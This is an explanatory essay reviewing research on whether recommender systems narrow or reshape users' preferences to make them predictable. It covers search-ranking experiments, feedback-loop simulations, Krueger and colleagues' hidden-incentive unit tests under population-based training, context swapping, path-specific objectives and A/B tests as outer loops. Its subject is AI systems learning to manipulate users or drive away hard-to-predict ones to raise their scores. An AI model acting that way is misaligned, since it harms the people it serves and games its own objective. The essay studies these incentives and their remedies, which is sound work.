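Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this kind of power in practice. They built a browser extension that rearranged the results of Google and Bing searches before the user saw them. For each search, the extension chose at random whether to leave the page alone, swap two of the top three results, or hide advertisements and shopping boxes. On Bing it only swapped the top two. The rearrangement took about 40 milliseconds, too little time for people to notice. The 85 participants used the extension for their everyday searches between September 2023 and January 2024, and the analysis covers 45,625 clicks, nearly 99% of them on Google.

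On Google, moving the top result down one place reduced its share of clicks from 43% to 24%, a loss of about 44%. Moving it down two places reduced its clicks by more than half. On the few pages that normally carried a shopping box, a top result that dropped one place beneath advertisements and a box got 66% fewer clicks than it did in first place with neither above it. The effect seemed larger on Bing than on Google, but the Bing sample was small.

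Whichever result came first got the most clicks on average, so the researchers conclude that all the orders they tried were close to stable. If an engine ranked results by raw clicks, almost any of these orders would, once in use, draw clicks that supported it. Relevance still affected clicks, since Google's first choice got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when they were put there.

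The experiment shows that a platform can redirect a lot of behaviour at once, which supports Russell's premise that what is on the screen changes what people do. It gives less support to the idea that people themselves change. The researchers assumed that rearranging one search does not affect how a person behaves in later ones, and they kept the changes small partly to make this reasonable. They also measured where clicks went but did not test whether the clicks became easier to predict. The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, although the European Commission had reported a similar effect in Britain for a drop of two places.

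A platform's influence over what people do on a page also has to be scaled by how much of their activity passes through that page. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give the example of a shopping site that gets 80% of its search visitors from Google, with 70% of those visitors arriving while the site ranks first or second. Allowing for a weaker effect when the site ranks second, they estimate that Google could influence about 30% of its traffic. Similarly, a feed that fills a small part of someone's day would have less power over her habits than its effect on individual clicks suggests.

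### Theory from 2025 and 2026

More recent work examines what observers can conclude when predictions change people. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) reviews 84 works and contrasts two medical cases. If a model predicts that a patient will probably die, doctors may withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then makes the forecast look accurate. If a model predicts that a patient will soon return to hospital, staff may prevent it by arranging extra care, which makes a useful forecast look wrong. A model's accuracy once it is in use is therefore a poor guide to how well it described people beforehand. A recommender whose forecasts improve over a year may have learned more about its users, changed them, or both.

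The original theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, however long it has been running and whatever came before it. This fits poorly with Russell's account, in which hundreds of small nudges add up over many days. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) uses a later version of the theory, in which people's next state depends on their current state as well as on the model. It examines how well a model trained on a sample will work for the whole population when the sample, the population or both react to the model.

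One example from Rodemann and colleagues is a navigation company that tests a new model on drivers in San Francisco before releasing it across the Bay Area. In the worst case, the test drivers adapt in ways that make the forecasts accurate, but the wider public reacts in ways that make them wrong, so the model performs excellently in the test and poorly after release. The researchers prove limits on the size of this gap, which depend partly on the share of test drivers who changed their route because of the predictions.

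They also find that the more a model changes people, the weaker the guarantee about what it has learned from them. They illustrate this with German employment records from 1975 to 2017, in an example where predictions decide which job seekers receive training. As the job centres assign more people to training, the upper limit grows on how far the model's error in the sample can be from its error in the population.

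## How feedback loops narrow behaviour without aiming to

The click example, in which ordinary retraining made people more predictable, assumed that people move towards the forecast. A recommender can produce a similar result without this assumption, because it determines what people can click and then learns from their clicks. This can happen even if the system gains nothing from predictability and does not plan beyond the next click.

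### One turn of the loop

A typical cycle has five steps, and most of them add a distortion.

1. The system ranks the catalogue by predicted clicks and shows the top few items. If it wrongly ranks an item low, the item stays off the screen, and nobody can correct the mistake by clicking it.
2. The person chooses from what is on the screen. She tends to click whatever comes first, even if she would prefer something lower down.
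3. The platform logs her click as a sign of what she likes. Unless it also logs what else she saw, the record mixes her taste with the system's earlier choices.
4. Engineers retrain the model on the log. Items that hardly anyone saw have few clicks, so the model may rate them as unappealing.
5. The new ranking gives more space to the items that already had most of it, and the cycle starts again.

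Suppose a viewer clicks 30% of the cookery videos she sees, 28% of the football and 26% of the jazz. The system starts by showing her all three equally often. After each round, it shows each subject in proportion to its share of her clicks.

| | Cookery | Football | Jazz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click when shown | 30% | 28% | 26% |
| Share of the screen at the start | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After 10 retrainings | 57% | 29% | 14% |
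| After 20 retrainings | 76% | 19% | 4% |

In the first round, 36% of her clicks go to cookery. After twenty retrainings the figure is 78%, so someone who guesses that her next click will be on cookery is right more than twice as often. Her tastes have not changed, and if she saw the three subjects equally often again, she would split her clicks almost evenly. Her overall click rate has risen only from 28% to 29.4%, and that gain comes from ordinary matching.

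The fault is counting clicks without dividing them by the number of times each subject appeared. Dividing would recover the true click rates, and shares of the screen based on those rates would stay at 36%, 33% and 31%.

A feedback loop can narrow the platform's data, the viewer's behaviour or her preferences. If she starts watching jazz on another service, the platform's data narrow but her behaviour and preferences do not. In the table, her behaviour narrows while her preferences stay the same. Her preferences would have narrowed if she had come to ignore jazz even when she saw it as often as cookery. Only a narrowing of preferences would match the claim in Russell's book.

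### Exposure recorded as taste

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates this loop with people whose tastes never change. "Algorithmic confounding" is the paper's name for the problem in the third step, where the data reflect both what people like and what an earlier system showed them.

In each of 100 rounds, 100 simulated people each choose one item, and nobody chooses the same item twice. They judge fairly accurately how much they would enjoy an item, but its position also affects their choice. The simulation multiplies the appeal of the item in nth place by n^−0.8, so the tenth item has to look more than six times as good as the first to be chosen over it.

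The researchers tested four common kinds of recommender. The first ranks items by popularity, the second matches items to a person's known interests, and the third uses the choices of the person's social contacts. The fourth, matrix factorisation, summarises each person and item by a few numbers learned from past choices. The researchers compared all four with a random ranking and with an ideal ranking based on each person's true enjoyment.

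To measure how alike two users became, the researchers divided the number of items both had chosen by the number either had chosen. People with similar tastes should choose some of the same things, so the researchers looked for overlap beyond what the ideal ranking produced. When they trained each recommender once, halfway through, similar users became slightly too alike and then returned to the ideal level. When they retrained it every round from the tenth onwards, the excess overlap kept growing under all four recommenders, without a matching gain in enjoyment. Users whom the system served badly tended to converge most on their nearest neighbours.

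The result is about similarity between people, not variety within one person's choices. Each simulated user ends with 100 different items, whichever recommender they use. Greater overlap between people would still help a system predict one person's choices from other people's records, but Chaney and colleagues did not measure this effect.

In a preliminary test, they also found that reweighting the data could raise enjoyment and reduce overlap at the same time. Such methods typically give more weight to choices the earlier system had made unlikely. So at least part of the convergence came from a correctable error in the training data, and a platform could have a commercial reason to correct it.

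### Popularity that feeds on itself

Popular items gain a lot from retraining because they appear in many people's records, so the system shows them to many people. Researchers often measure the resulting concentration of sales with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if all items sell equally and close to 1 if a few items account for nearly all sales.

*The Diversity Paradox Revisited* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2026) simulated two years of monthly retraining for eight recommenders, starting from the real purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening records of 366 users of the music site Last.fm. Each time a simulated user picked an item, she had a fixed chance of taking it from a list of 20 recommendations, and otherwise picked for herself. This fixed chance is called the adoption rate.

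With one recommender on the Amazon data, the Gini coefficient for all sales rose from 0.71 when nobody followed recommendations to 0.95 when everyone always did. Coffee, the best seller, sold 36% more at an adoption rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, while sales of electrical outlets fell by 86%. Under three of the recommenders, full adoption more than doubled the overlap between customers.

The Last.fm results were much milder. Overlap between listeners rose by 15% at most, and the most popular music gained almost no new listeners. Its extra plays came from people who already listened to it. Concentrated demand can therefore mean either that people are converging on the same things or that each person is replaying their own favourites.

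The evidence on variety within one person's choices is harder to interpret. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) reported that the loop makes individual shopping more varied but total sales less varied. The 2026 paper calls the individual gains illusory, because each person's consumption grew more uneven over time at every adoption rate.

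However, the narrowing also occurs when the adoption rate is zero, meaning nobody follows a recommendation, so a recommender cannot be the only cause. The simulated people already have narrow habits, because when they choose for themselves, 40% of their options come from their own past purchases and 40% from current best sellers. Comparing different adoption rates at the same date isolates the recommender's effect better. Compared this way, people in the Last.fm simulation who relied more on recommendations ended up spreading their listening more evenly, though with some recommenders they did so only across music they already knew.

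### Tastes that follow the feed

Repeated exposure to something can make people like it more, which psychologists call the mere-exposure effect. If feeds work this way, a feedback loop could narrow people's preferences as well as their behaviour. Two groups of researchers have built models in which recommendations change tastes, but both groups assumed the change rather than measuring it.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, give a person an interest score, μ, for each item. Her chance of clicking is p = 1/(1 + e^−μ), so a score of 0 means 50%, 1 means 73% and 3 means 95%. When the system shows her the item, her score rises by a small step δ if she clicks and falls by δ if she does not. On average it changes by

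δp − δ(1 − p) = δ(2p − 1).

If δ is positive, her interest tends to grow in items she clicks more than half the time and to shrink in the others. With δ at 0.01, her click rate takes about 280 showings to climb from 73% to 95%. The variance of her click then falls from 0.20 to 0.05, so even a perfect model would make smaller errors than before. Russell describes this kind of change in a person, but here the system only has to keep showing her the item.

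The researchers call a user's interest degenerate if it moves arbitrarily far from where it began. They prove that interest in an item is certain to degenerate if the system never stops showing the item, each change in interest is limited in size, and the average push away from the middle stays above some fixed amount at both extremes. A random feed would have the same effect, but more slowly.

The conclusion therefore depends on whether real interest behaves like this. In a simpler version of the model, each showing changes μ to (1 + k)μ + b. If k is positive, interest rises or falls without limit, but if k is between −2 and 0, it settles at −b/k. Boredom would make k negative. The paper's simulation draws δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so for about half the items a click lowers interest, which pulls it back towards the middle. The paper applies the theorem to every item, but these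 items do not meet its condition about the average push.

Jiang and colleagues compared five systems, each of which showed a person 5 items out of 100 at a time for 5,000 rounds. An "optimal oracle", which chose items by how quickly her interest in them would grow, changed her interests fastest. Next came an "oracle" that had access to her current interests and showed her the five items that interested her most, then two bandit algorithms that had to learn from her clicks, and last a random feed. Every system except the random feed soon concentrated on about five items. Only the optimal oracle took future interest into account, so in this model considering future interest speeds up the narrowing but is not necessary for it.

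Exploration, or showing items other than the current favourites, usually slows the narrowing. But a little random noise made the ordinary oracle narrow interests faster. Without noise, it kept showing the five items the person liked best at the start, whereas noise helped it find others whose appeal grew more quickly. With more noise, the narrowing slowed again. A steady supply of new items also helps, because a system with a fixed catalogue has to repeat items. When five new items arrived every round, interests stopped drifting ever further under the bandits and the random feed, but not under either oracle.

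Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, assume that preferences move towards whatever a person sees, whether or not she likes it:

new preference = old preference + β × (item shown − old preference).

Suppose tastes lie on a scale from 0 for cookery to 1 for football. If β is 0.1, someone at 0.2 who sees a football video moves to 0.28. In the model, β shrinks over time because early experiences tend to shape tastes most. The recommender is a bandit algorithm that assumes tastes never change, so it cannot plan to change them.

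Even so, the researchers find that under certain conditions the system's estimates come to match people's actual preferences, partly because those preferences "take simpler forms". Everyone's preferences end at the same point if the system explores a lot, while people form groups around particular items if it mostly repeats its best guess. In one simulation of 100 people, about 70 came to prefer the same item. People become easier to learn about because they differ less from one another. But the irreducible error, which can fall in the earlier model, stays the same here because each response contains random noise that the recommendations do not affect.

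The two models also give different results for exploration. A random feed changes people the least in the first model, but in the second it erases the differences between them. The results differ because the models are built on different assumptions about psychology, so we can't tell from the models alone whether a more varied feed would protect people's tastes.

Lankireddy and colleagues also found that the system could give infrequent visitors the wrong recommendations. In one example, a person who made 2% of all visits got the recommendations meant for a more frequent visitor with a similar profile, and her tastes shifted toward them. When she made 49% of visits, the system could distinguish between the two people.

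### People who narrow their own choices

People may also narrow their choices without any recommender. *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble* (Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar, 2019) models people who do not know how much they will enjoy an item until they try it. They also learn something about similar items each time they try one.

In their example, a person has no particular expectations of four items, tries one, and gets a value of 0.5 from it. She now expects 0.25 from the two most similar items and 0.125 from the least similar, so she chooses a similar one next. If the first item had disappointed her, at −0.5, she would expect −0.25 from the similar items and −0.125 from the least similar. But she would be more certain about the similar ones, and if she dislikes risk enough, she would choose one of them anyway.

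In the simulations, each person made 20 choices from 200 items. Without recommendations, a person's consecutive choices tended to become more similar over time, especially if the person disliked risk. Recommendations reduced this effect because they told people about items far from those they had tried. They also left people better off on average. But everyone received the same information about which items were generally good, so different people's choices became more alike.

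Narrow choices were not always a bad sign. Among people who did not mind risk and had no recommendations, those with the most varied choices tended to enjoy them less, because disappointment drove them to try something different.

The recommender in this model knows from the start how good each item generally is and does not learn it from clicks. The model therefore has no retraining loop, so we can't tell from it whether the benefits would persist with one. Still, Aridor and colleagues give a plausible reason why a person's record might narrow even if the recommender were making her choices more varied than they would be without it.

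People can learn about the system in a similar way. Suppose a listener searches twice for Portuguese folk music and gets poor results both times. She may stop searching for it and play the pop mixes that the service does well. The service then collects less data about folk music, so its next model will probably handle it worse. Her behaviour on the service becomes easier to predict, though she may still want folk music and buy it elsewhere. The models above leave out this kind of learning, so they give no estimate of the size of its effect.

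### Users who leave

If the people a system serves badly leave, the remaining users can look more predictable even though nobody has changed. Suppose a platform has 500 users whose next choice it could predict at best 90% of the time, and 500 with more varied habits, for whom the limit is 50%. The average limit is 70%. If 2% of the first group and 10% of the second leave each month, about 392 and 141 remain after a year, and the average limit rises to 79%.

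This rise of nine points comes entirely from users leaving. The platform has not gained, since it has lost nearly half its users. Retraining could make the problem worse, because the next model would have less data on people with varied habits and might serve them even less well. When people visit less often rather than leave, any average that counts clicks instead of people changes in a similar way.

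The simulations above cannot measure this, because none of them lets dissatisfied users leave. Chaney and colleagues had everyone choose an item in every round. Barlacchi and colleagues kept only people who were active in the original data for at least three months of each year, and copied each person's level of activity from those records.

A platform can separate departures from real change by comparing the remaining users with their own earlier records. In the example, the two groups would still have limits of 90% and 50%, so the platform would find no change in anyone who stayed.

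## Which training methods can find the strategy

The feedback loops described so far narrow behaviour even when the system gains nothing from the narrowing. Russell's argument, however, depends on training that gives a recommendation credit for its effect on a person's later clicks, and not every training method can do this. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020), part of the line of work that Hubinger pointed to, tested several methods on small artificial problems. Auto-induced distributional shift is the paper's term for a change that a system's outputs cause in its own later data. It includes both changing users' interests and driving some users away.

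### Present, revealed and pursued

In the paper's terms, an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise the system's measured performance. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than by chance, and hidden otherwise. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

If some readers of a news site are easier to predict than others, a recommender scored on accuracy has an incentive to drive away the less predictable ones. This incentive stays hidden if each update uses only the result of the latest recommendation. Engineers might reveal it by adding an outer loop, which compares whole recommenders by their results and keeps the best. Even then, the recommender might not learn to drive readers away, either because it is too hard to predict which articles would do so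 or because ordinary matching of articles to readers raises its score more. Groff's objection from size is an example of the second reason.

Hiding an incentive does not rule out the behaviour, since a recommender can still drive readers away by accident. It also gives the system no reason to keep people as they are, which Krueger and colleagues think is often preferable because people should remain free to change their minds in response to good arguments.

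### An investment in one user

The earlier example of a user with two moods shows when a recommender gets more clicks by changing a person. She clicks 40% of items that match her mood and 10% of the rest, and the recommender cannot detect her mood. Suppose she wants A in 40% of sessions and B in 60%, and sees one item per session. Showing B yields an average of 0.6 × 0.40 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.28 clicks per session, and showing A yields 0.22. Suppose also that after ten showings of A she wants A in 90% of sessions from then on, and that showing B has no such effect. Showing A then yields 0.37.

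| Sessions so far | Total clicks, always B | Total clicks, always A | Latest session, B | Latest session, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.96 | 1.54 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 14 | 3.92 | 3.68 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 17 | 4.76 | 4.79 | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| 28 | 7.84 | 8.86 | 0.28 | 0.37 |

The strategy loses 0.06 clicks in each of the first ten sessions, or 0.6 in total. It gains 0.09 clicks in each later session, so it has made up the loss by the 17th session.

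Long-horizon learners usually give less weight to later rewards. They multiply a click n sessions ahead by γⁿ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The investment breaks even when

0.06 × (1 + γ + … + γ⁹) = 0.09 × (γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + …).

Summing both series gives 0.06 × (1 − γ¹⁰) = 0.09 × γ¹⁰, so γ¹⁰ = 0.4 and γ is about 0.912. A system would gain by changing her if its discount factor per session were 0.95, but not if it were 0.90.

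The answer changes if showing B would settle her preference on B equally well. B then earns 0.28 in each of the first ten sessions and 0.37 afterwards. A system that counts only immediate clicks shows B from the start and ends up with an equally settled user, without giving up any clicks. A long-horizon system would show her the same items. The training method therefore matters only when the item that changes her is not the one she is most likely to click. The user reallyeli proposed this kind of choice as a test.

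### Where the later clicks are counted

In offline supervised learning, each update compares a forecast with a click in a fixed log. The forecast cannot change the log, so the update does not reflect any later benefit of changing a user. A different label can change this. If engineers train the model to predict clicks over the following month, and some people in the log happened to see A ten times, the label includes the benefit.

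In online learning, the model updates as new results arrive, so the data reflect changes in the user. But the usual methods credit each click to the forecast just before it. If the user becomes easier to predict in session 11, the error falls in session 11, and the update doesn't credit anything the model did in session 1. Making users easier to predict would still reduce the model's error, but these updates don't teach the model to do it.

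A myopic bandit, which learns only from the immediate reward of each item, has the same limit, but it can still change the user by accident. Suppose it shows A in 5% of sessions to keep its estimates current, and the ten showings need not be consecutive. After about 200 sessions, she has seen A ten times and is fixed on it. The click rate for B drops to 0.13 and the rate for A rises to 0.37, so a bandit with up-to-date estimates switches to A. The result matches what a planning system would have produced, even though no update credited the early showings with the later clicks.

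Long-horizon reinforcement learning does credit a user's later visits, provided that the discount factor is high enough and the training sequences include those visits rather than stopping when she logs off. The system also has to try the strategy before it can learn that the strategy works. If the ten showings had to be consecutive, random exploration at 5% would produce a given run of ten about once in ten trillion attempts.

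An outer loop can count later clicks even if the learners inside it do not. For the user above, an outer loop that compares total clicks will select the version that always shows A if it makes the comparison at session 17 or later. If it compares only the latest session, it will select that version from session 11, because the clicks lost in earlier sessions are not counted. So measuring a single session can favour giving up early clicks for later ones more than measuring the whole period does.

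### A forecasting test

Krueger and colleagues built what they call unit tests, named after the small checks programmers run on single parts of a program. In each test, the learner can raise its future performance by changing its own data, and it passes if it does not do so.

In the supervised test, the learner forecasts two random numbers in every round, both with an average of zero. If its forecast for the second number is above 0.5, the first number is exactly zero in the next round. Otherwise, the first number has variance σ². Raising the second forecast from 0 to just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error in the current round and removes σ² from the error in the next, so over time this lowers the total error if σ² is more than 0.25.

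Ordinary training misses this strategy because it reduces only the current error. Retraining missed the calming forecast in the earlier example for the same reason, since the current error was lowest at a forecast of zero. In the experiments, ordinary training did not find the strategy.

The researchers then added population-based training, the method in Hubinger's example. After a set interval, their version replaced the worst 20% of learners with copies of the best 20%. It also varied settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment. The copies kept what the originals had learned as well as their settings, so copying could directly spread a forecast above 0.5. The researchers scored each learner on the last step of the interval, where a learner forecasting zero has an expected error of 1 + σ², while a learner that has stayed just above 0.5 has one of about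 1.25.

Learners often failed the test under population-based training. Larger populations and shorter intervals made failure more likely. A larger population is more likely to contain a learner that happens to be above 0.5, and a shorter interval gives the outer loop more chances to copy it.

### A game against one's past self

The second unit test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting, but both would do better if both cooperated than if both defected. In this version, the learner plays against its own previous move.

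| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next round's reward by a full point. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, and a learner passes the test if it does. The plain learner passed using REINFORCE, which makes an action more likely when a high reward follows it, with a discount factor of zero. Under population-based training, learners often cooperated, even when the outer loop selected after every round.

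That last result is surprising, because an outer loop that measures one round has no longer a time horizon than the learners inside it. If one of five cooperating learners switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 for a round, and the outer loop copies it over one of the others. Two rounds after the switch, both defectors have also defected in the previous round, so they earn −1/2, while the three cooperators still earn 0. The outer loop then starts copying cooperators again. A learner's current policy predicts its previous move well, so selecting for high current reward also selects for the past moves that raised it.

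Krueger and colleagues tested this explanation separately from the simpler one, that an outer loop adds up rewards over a longer period. They first replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise total reward over each interval. Cooperation then appeared only when the interval was longer than one round, so measuring reward over a longer period can be enough by itself to produce cooperation.

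They then removed the outer loop and used Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and usually picks the higher. With a discount factor of zero, the estimate is just an average of immediate rewards. If f is the share of rounds in which the previous move matched the current one (taken, for simplicity, to be the same for both actions), the averages are

defecting: 1/2 − f, and cooperating: f − 1.

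When the previous move is equally likely to be either, f is 0.5 and defecting looks better, averaging 0 against −0.5 for cooperating. But a learner that mostly repeats itself has a high f, and when f is above 0.75, cooperating looks better. The average then mixes the effect of an action with the circumstances in which the learner usually takes it. A bandit has the same problem if it shows A in long runs, because it then measures A mainly on people whom A has already changed.

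In the main experiment, Q-learning failed in 3 of 5 runs, cooperating 80 to 90% of the time. In the larger set of runs in the appendix, it failed in 10 of 30. The researchers had given the learner one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting and set its previous move to "cooperate". Without help of this kind, it always learned to defect. The test therefore shows that a learner with no look-ahead can fail, but provides little evidence of how often one would fail in practice.

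Economists have found a related error in pricing software. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) studies two Q-learners that play the prisoner's dilemma against each other with no memory of past moves. When one starts to defect, the other soon follows, and the estimated value of defecting falls quickly. Neither player now cooperates much, so the estimated value of cooperating hardly changes and still reflects the period when both cooperated. Both players then return to cooperating. The cycle disappears if the learners update their estimates for all actions at the same speed. By analogy, a recommender would be less prone to the error if its estimates for rarely shown items were as current as those for popular ones.

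It is less clear whether such failures last. Krueger and colleagues extended their runs from 3,000 rounds to 50,000 and still saw cooperation, but they did not prove that it would last forever. Xu and Zhao (2024), in *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, prove for a class of two-player games that cooperation between Q-learners eventually breaks down if both keep exploring. In their simulations, the time this takes grows faster than exponentially with the discount factor. A learner with a discount factor of zero should therefore recover relatively soon. But the learner in the unit test plays against itself and averages its whole history, so each new result changes its estimates less than the one before, and an early mistake could persist.

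### A simulated news site

The unit tests contain no people, so Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. At each step, the simulation draws a reader, favoring the more loyal types, and a small neural network picks the top article. The reader's loyalty then changes according to how much that article interests her, and her interest in its topic always rises. The audience can therefore become easier to serve because readers' interests shift or because the mix of readers changes.

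The researchers ran 20 trials, each with 20 recommenders, with and without population-based training, in which an outer loop selected for accuracy every ten steps. With population-based training, accuracy rose faster, readers' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of reader usually made up almost the whole audience.

The simulation assumes that people grow more interested in whatever they see, so some drift was certain. The researchers found that the outer loop added to it. More accurate recommenders also cause more drift because they show people their favourite topics more often, so the researchers compared drift at equal accuracy. Recommenders under population-based training caused less drift than the others below 60% accuracy and more above it. The researchers take this to mean that only fairly strong recommenders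 can exploit the incentive.

Comparing at equal accuracy doesn't fully separate the causes, because drift can itself raise accuracy. The results also held only if the types of reader were about equally common at first and loyalty changed faster than interests. The researchers measured how far interests had moved but didn't test whether the changed readers were easier for a fresh model to predict under equal conditions.

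### Context swapping and later work

As a remedy, the paper proposes context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that makes a sacrifice then leaves the benefit to whichever learner arrives next. This lowers its score relative to its rival's, so the outer loop does not favor copying it. The method requires more copies of the environment than there are steps between selections. Otherwise, a learner could return to the copy where it made the sacrifice in time to benefit from it.

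Context swapping reduced failures in both unit tests to nearly the level of plain training, although cooperation still reached 20% with only ten learners and selection after every round. With swapping, Q-learning passed all 30 runs. *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, an earlier workshop paper by Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues, reported that a remedy worked in a simple environment. On the news site, however, swapping made no clear difference to the drift under population-based training. The copies of the site start with identical readers but become different over time, so a good recommendation in one copy may be a bad one in the next.

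In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) reran the news simulation with minor changes and 100 random starting points. Context swapping slowed the drift at first because it slowed learning, but it later led to more drift as accuracy improved. They point out that learners keep returning to the same copies, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

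Their alternative has the outer loop score a recommender as if readers' interests had stayed at a baseline, such as their original values or the values they would have reached under random recommendations. A recommender can then respond to changes in taste, but causing those changes doesn't help it get selected.

In the paper's own small test, a person blocks the short path to an ice cream. The software can either take a long route for a reward of 1 or push the person into a river and take the short route for a reward of 10. Ordinary learning software pushes the person. Software scored as if the person were still on the path takes the long route, but it will use the short one if the person ends up in the river by accident.

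On the news site, three versions of this method reduced the drift by similar amounts with little loss of accuracy, but substantial drift remained. Even random recommendations moved readers' interests. The method also requires a model of how people would have developed under other recommendations. Farquhar and colleagues note that experiments generally cannot provide such a model for effects that unfold over several steps.

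### Product testing as an outer loop

Companies commonly use A/B tests to choose between versions of a product. A team releases the version that does best on a measure such as clicks or viewing time, and later versions must beat it to replace it. This process has the form of an outer loop, and it could select for versions that change people even if every model inside the product were myopic. Whether it would depends on how the team runs the tests.

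An A/B test can find the strategy only if it keeps the same people in each group. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (Li and Yu, 2024) describes two designs at YouTube. A user experiment keeps each person in the same group, while a user-day experiment draws new people every day. The version that always shows A would lose a user-day test however long it ran, because it would keep receiving people who had mostly used the standard version. Drawing new people every day therefore works much like context swapping.

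The length of a user experiment also matters. If our user visits once a day, the version that shows A loses a one-week or two-week test on total clicks but wins a four-week test. It would also win the two-week test if the team counted only clicks on the last day. A short measurement is therefore no safeguard when people have already used the version under test for a long time.

Noise is the next obstacle. Li and Yu averaged the results of 500 YouTube experiments and found that the margin of error for daily active users was only 24% narrower after 14 days than after one. Fourteen days with new people each day would have narrowed it by 73%. The same people tend to repeat their habits, so each extra day adds little information. If ρ is the correlation between one person's results on different days, the margin after T days, relative to the first day, is about

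√(1/T + ρ(T − 1)/T).

A 24% reduction implies that ρ is about 0.55, in which case even an infinitely long test would narrow the margin by only about 26%. A team that wants to detect changes in people must keep the same participants throughout, and for measures like this one it has to reduce noise mainly by including more participants.

The formula also assumes that a version's effect stays the same from day to day, but the effect of showing A is negative at first and positive later. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on tests in which users adapt to a change, warns that if daily results are still rising or falling when the test ends, they cannot directly give the long-term effect.

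A test needs more people when such users are rarer. To detect the difference between 0.37 and 0.28 clicks at two standard errors, a team needs about 215 people in each group, with one item each. If only one user in a hundred could be changed in this way, and the two versions served everyone else equally well, the average difference would shrink to 0.0009 and the team would need over two million people in each group, which only a very large platform could provide.

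Selection must also happen often enough for small advantages to build up. The rerun of the news simulation lasted 2,000 steps, with selection every ten steps, for a total of 200 rounds. At two weeks per round, 200 successive product tests would take more than seven years. Companies run many tests in parallel, which speeds up the search, but they test versions that engineers have proposed. Population-based training copies whatever a successful recommender has learned, which companies do not normally do.

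There is nevertheless clear evidence that product tests can detect changes in users. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe studies at Google that usually lasted about three months. After each test, both groups received the same version for a while, so any remaining difference had to come from their earlier experience. To track the change during the test, the team also compared long-term participants with people who had received the new version for only one day. Across ten changes to the number and ranking of search ads, people's willingness to click ads gradually moved towards a new level that depended on the quality of the ads they had seen.

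The team used these results to model long-term effects, and in 2011 Google changed its ad-ranking formula to account for them. The later behaviour of changed users did then affect which ads people saw, but engineers had designed special tests to find this effect and deliberately added it to the formula. Hohnhold and colleagues say that long-term effects are often much subtler than immediate ones, and that even small seasonal changes in the immediate effect can hide them. An ordinary test would probably have missed them. The team measured users' willingness to click, not their predictability. One result of the work was that Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years.

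Long tests can also make a version look better for the wrong reason. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a Microsoft paper, lists problems including survivorship bias, which distorts results when some users leave. It also describes a search engine whose results get worse, so people search more at first but eventually abandon it. A team that scored recommenders by their average accuracy on the remaining users could choose the version that had driven away the least predictable people.

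## What would show that the shaping is deliberate

Suppose a video platform finds that its users have become easier to predict over a year, and suppose this happened because individual users changed, not because hard-to-predict users left. At least four explanations would fit.

- Design: people at the company wanted steadier users. They might, for example, have told engineers to fill each feed from only three subjects, so that advertisers would know what they were buying.
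- Learned strategy: nobody asked for steadier users, but training rewarded the system for clicks that came long after each item, and it learned to make people steadier because this brought more clicks.
- Selection: each model learned only from the next click, but an outer loop, such as a series of product tests, kept the versions that had made their users steadier, because those versions scored better.
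- Side effect: the system showed people what they were likely to click, and their habits narrowed as a result. This would have happened even if the platform had gained nothing from it.

More than one of these can be true, and one can turn into another. For example, narrowing that began as a side effect becomes deliberate if a manager notices that it has raised revenue and keeps the feed as it is for that reason.

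A court might not need to know which explanation is right. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025), which discusses chatbots under European law, lists several ways to attribute an intention to an AI system, based on the aims of its designers, the product or the user, or on effects that somebody could have foreseen, as in negligence. A platform that could have foreseen the narrowing might therefore be responsible for it even if it was a side effect. Russell makes the more specific claim that the system changes people in order to make them predictable.

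### A definition that does not need awareness

In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects an objective. They add that this definition implies nothing about machine minds and does not excuse the designers.

Intent is different from incentive, since a system may never pursue an incentive that is present. Conversely, there is a tiny probability that a network with random parameters would behave like a skilled manipulator, even though no training had rewarded it for doing so.

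Researchers can draw a system's incentives as a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The nodes stand for the system's decisions, its rewards and other relevant variables, such as a viewer's interests. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to define instrumental control incentives. A system has such an incentive over a variable if controlling that variable is a means to more reward. A diagram allows this only if a path of arrows runs from a decision, through the variable, to a reward. For a system that maximises clicks, the path runs from the items on the screen, through the viewer's later interests, to her later clicks.

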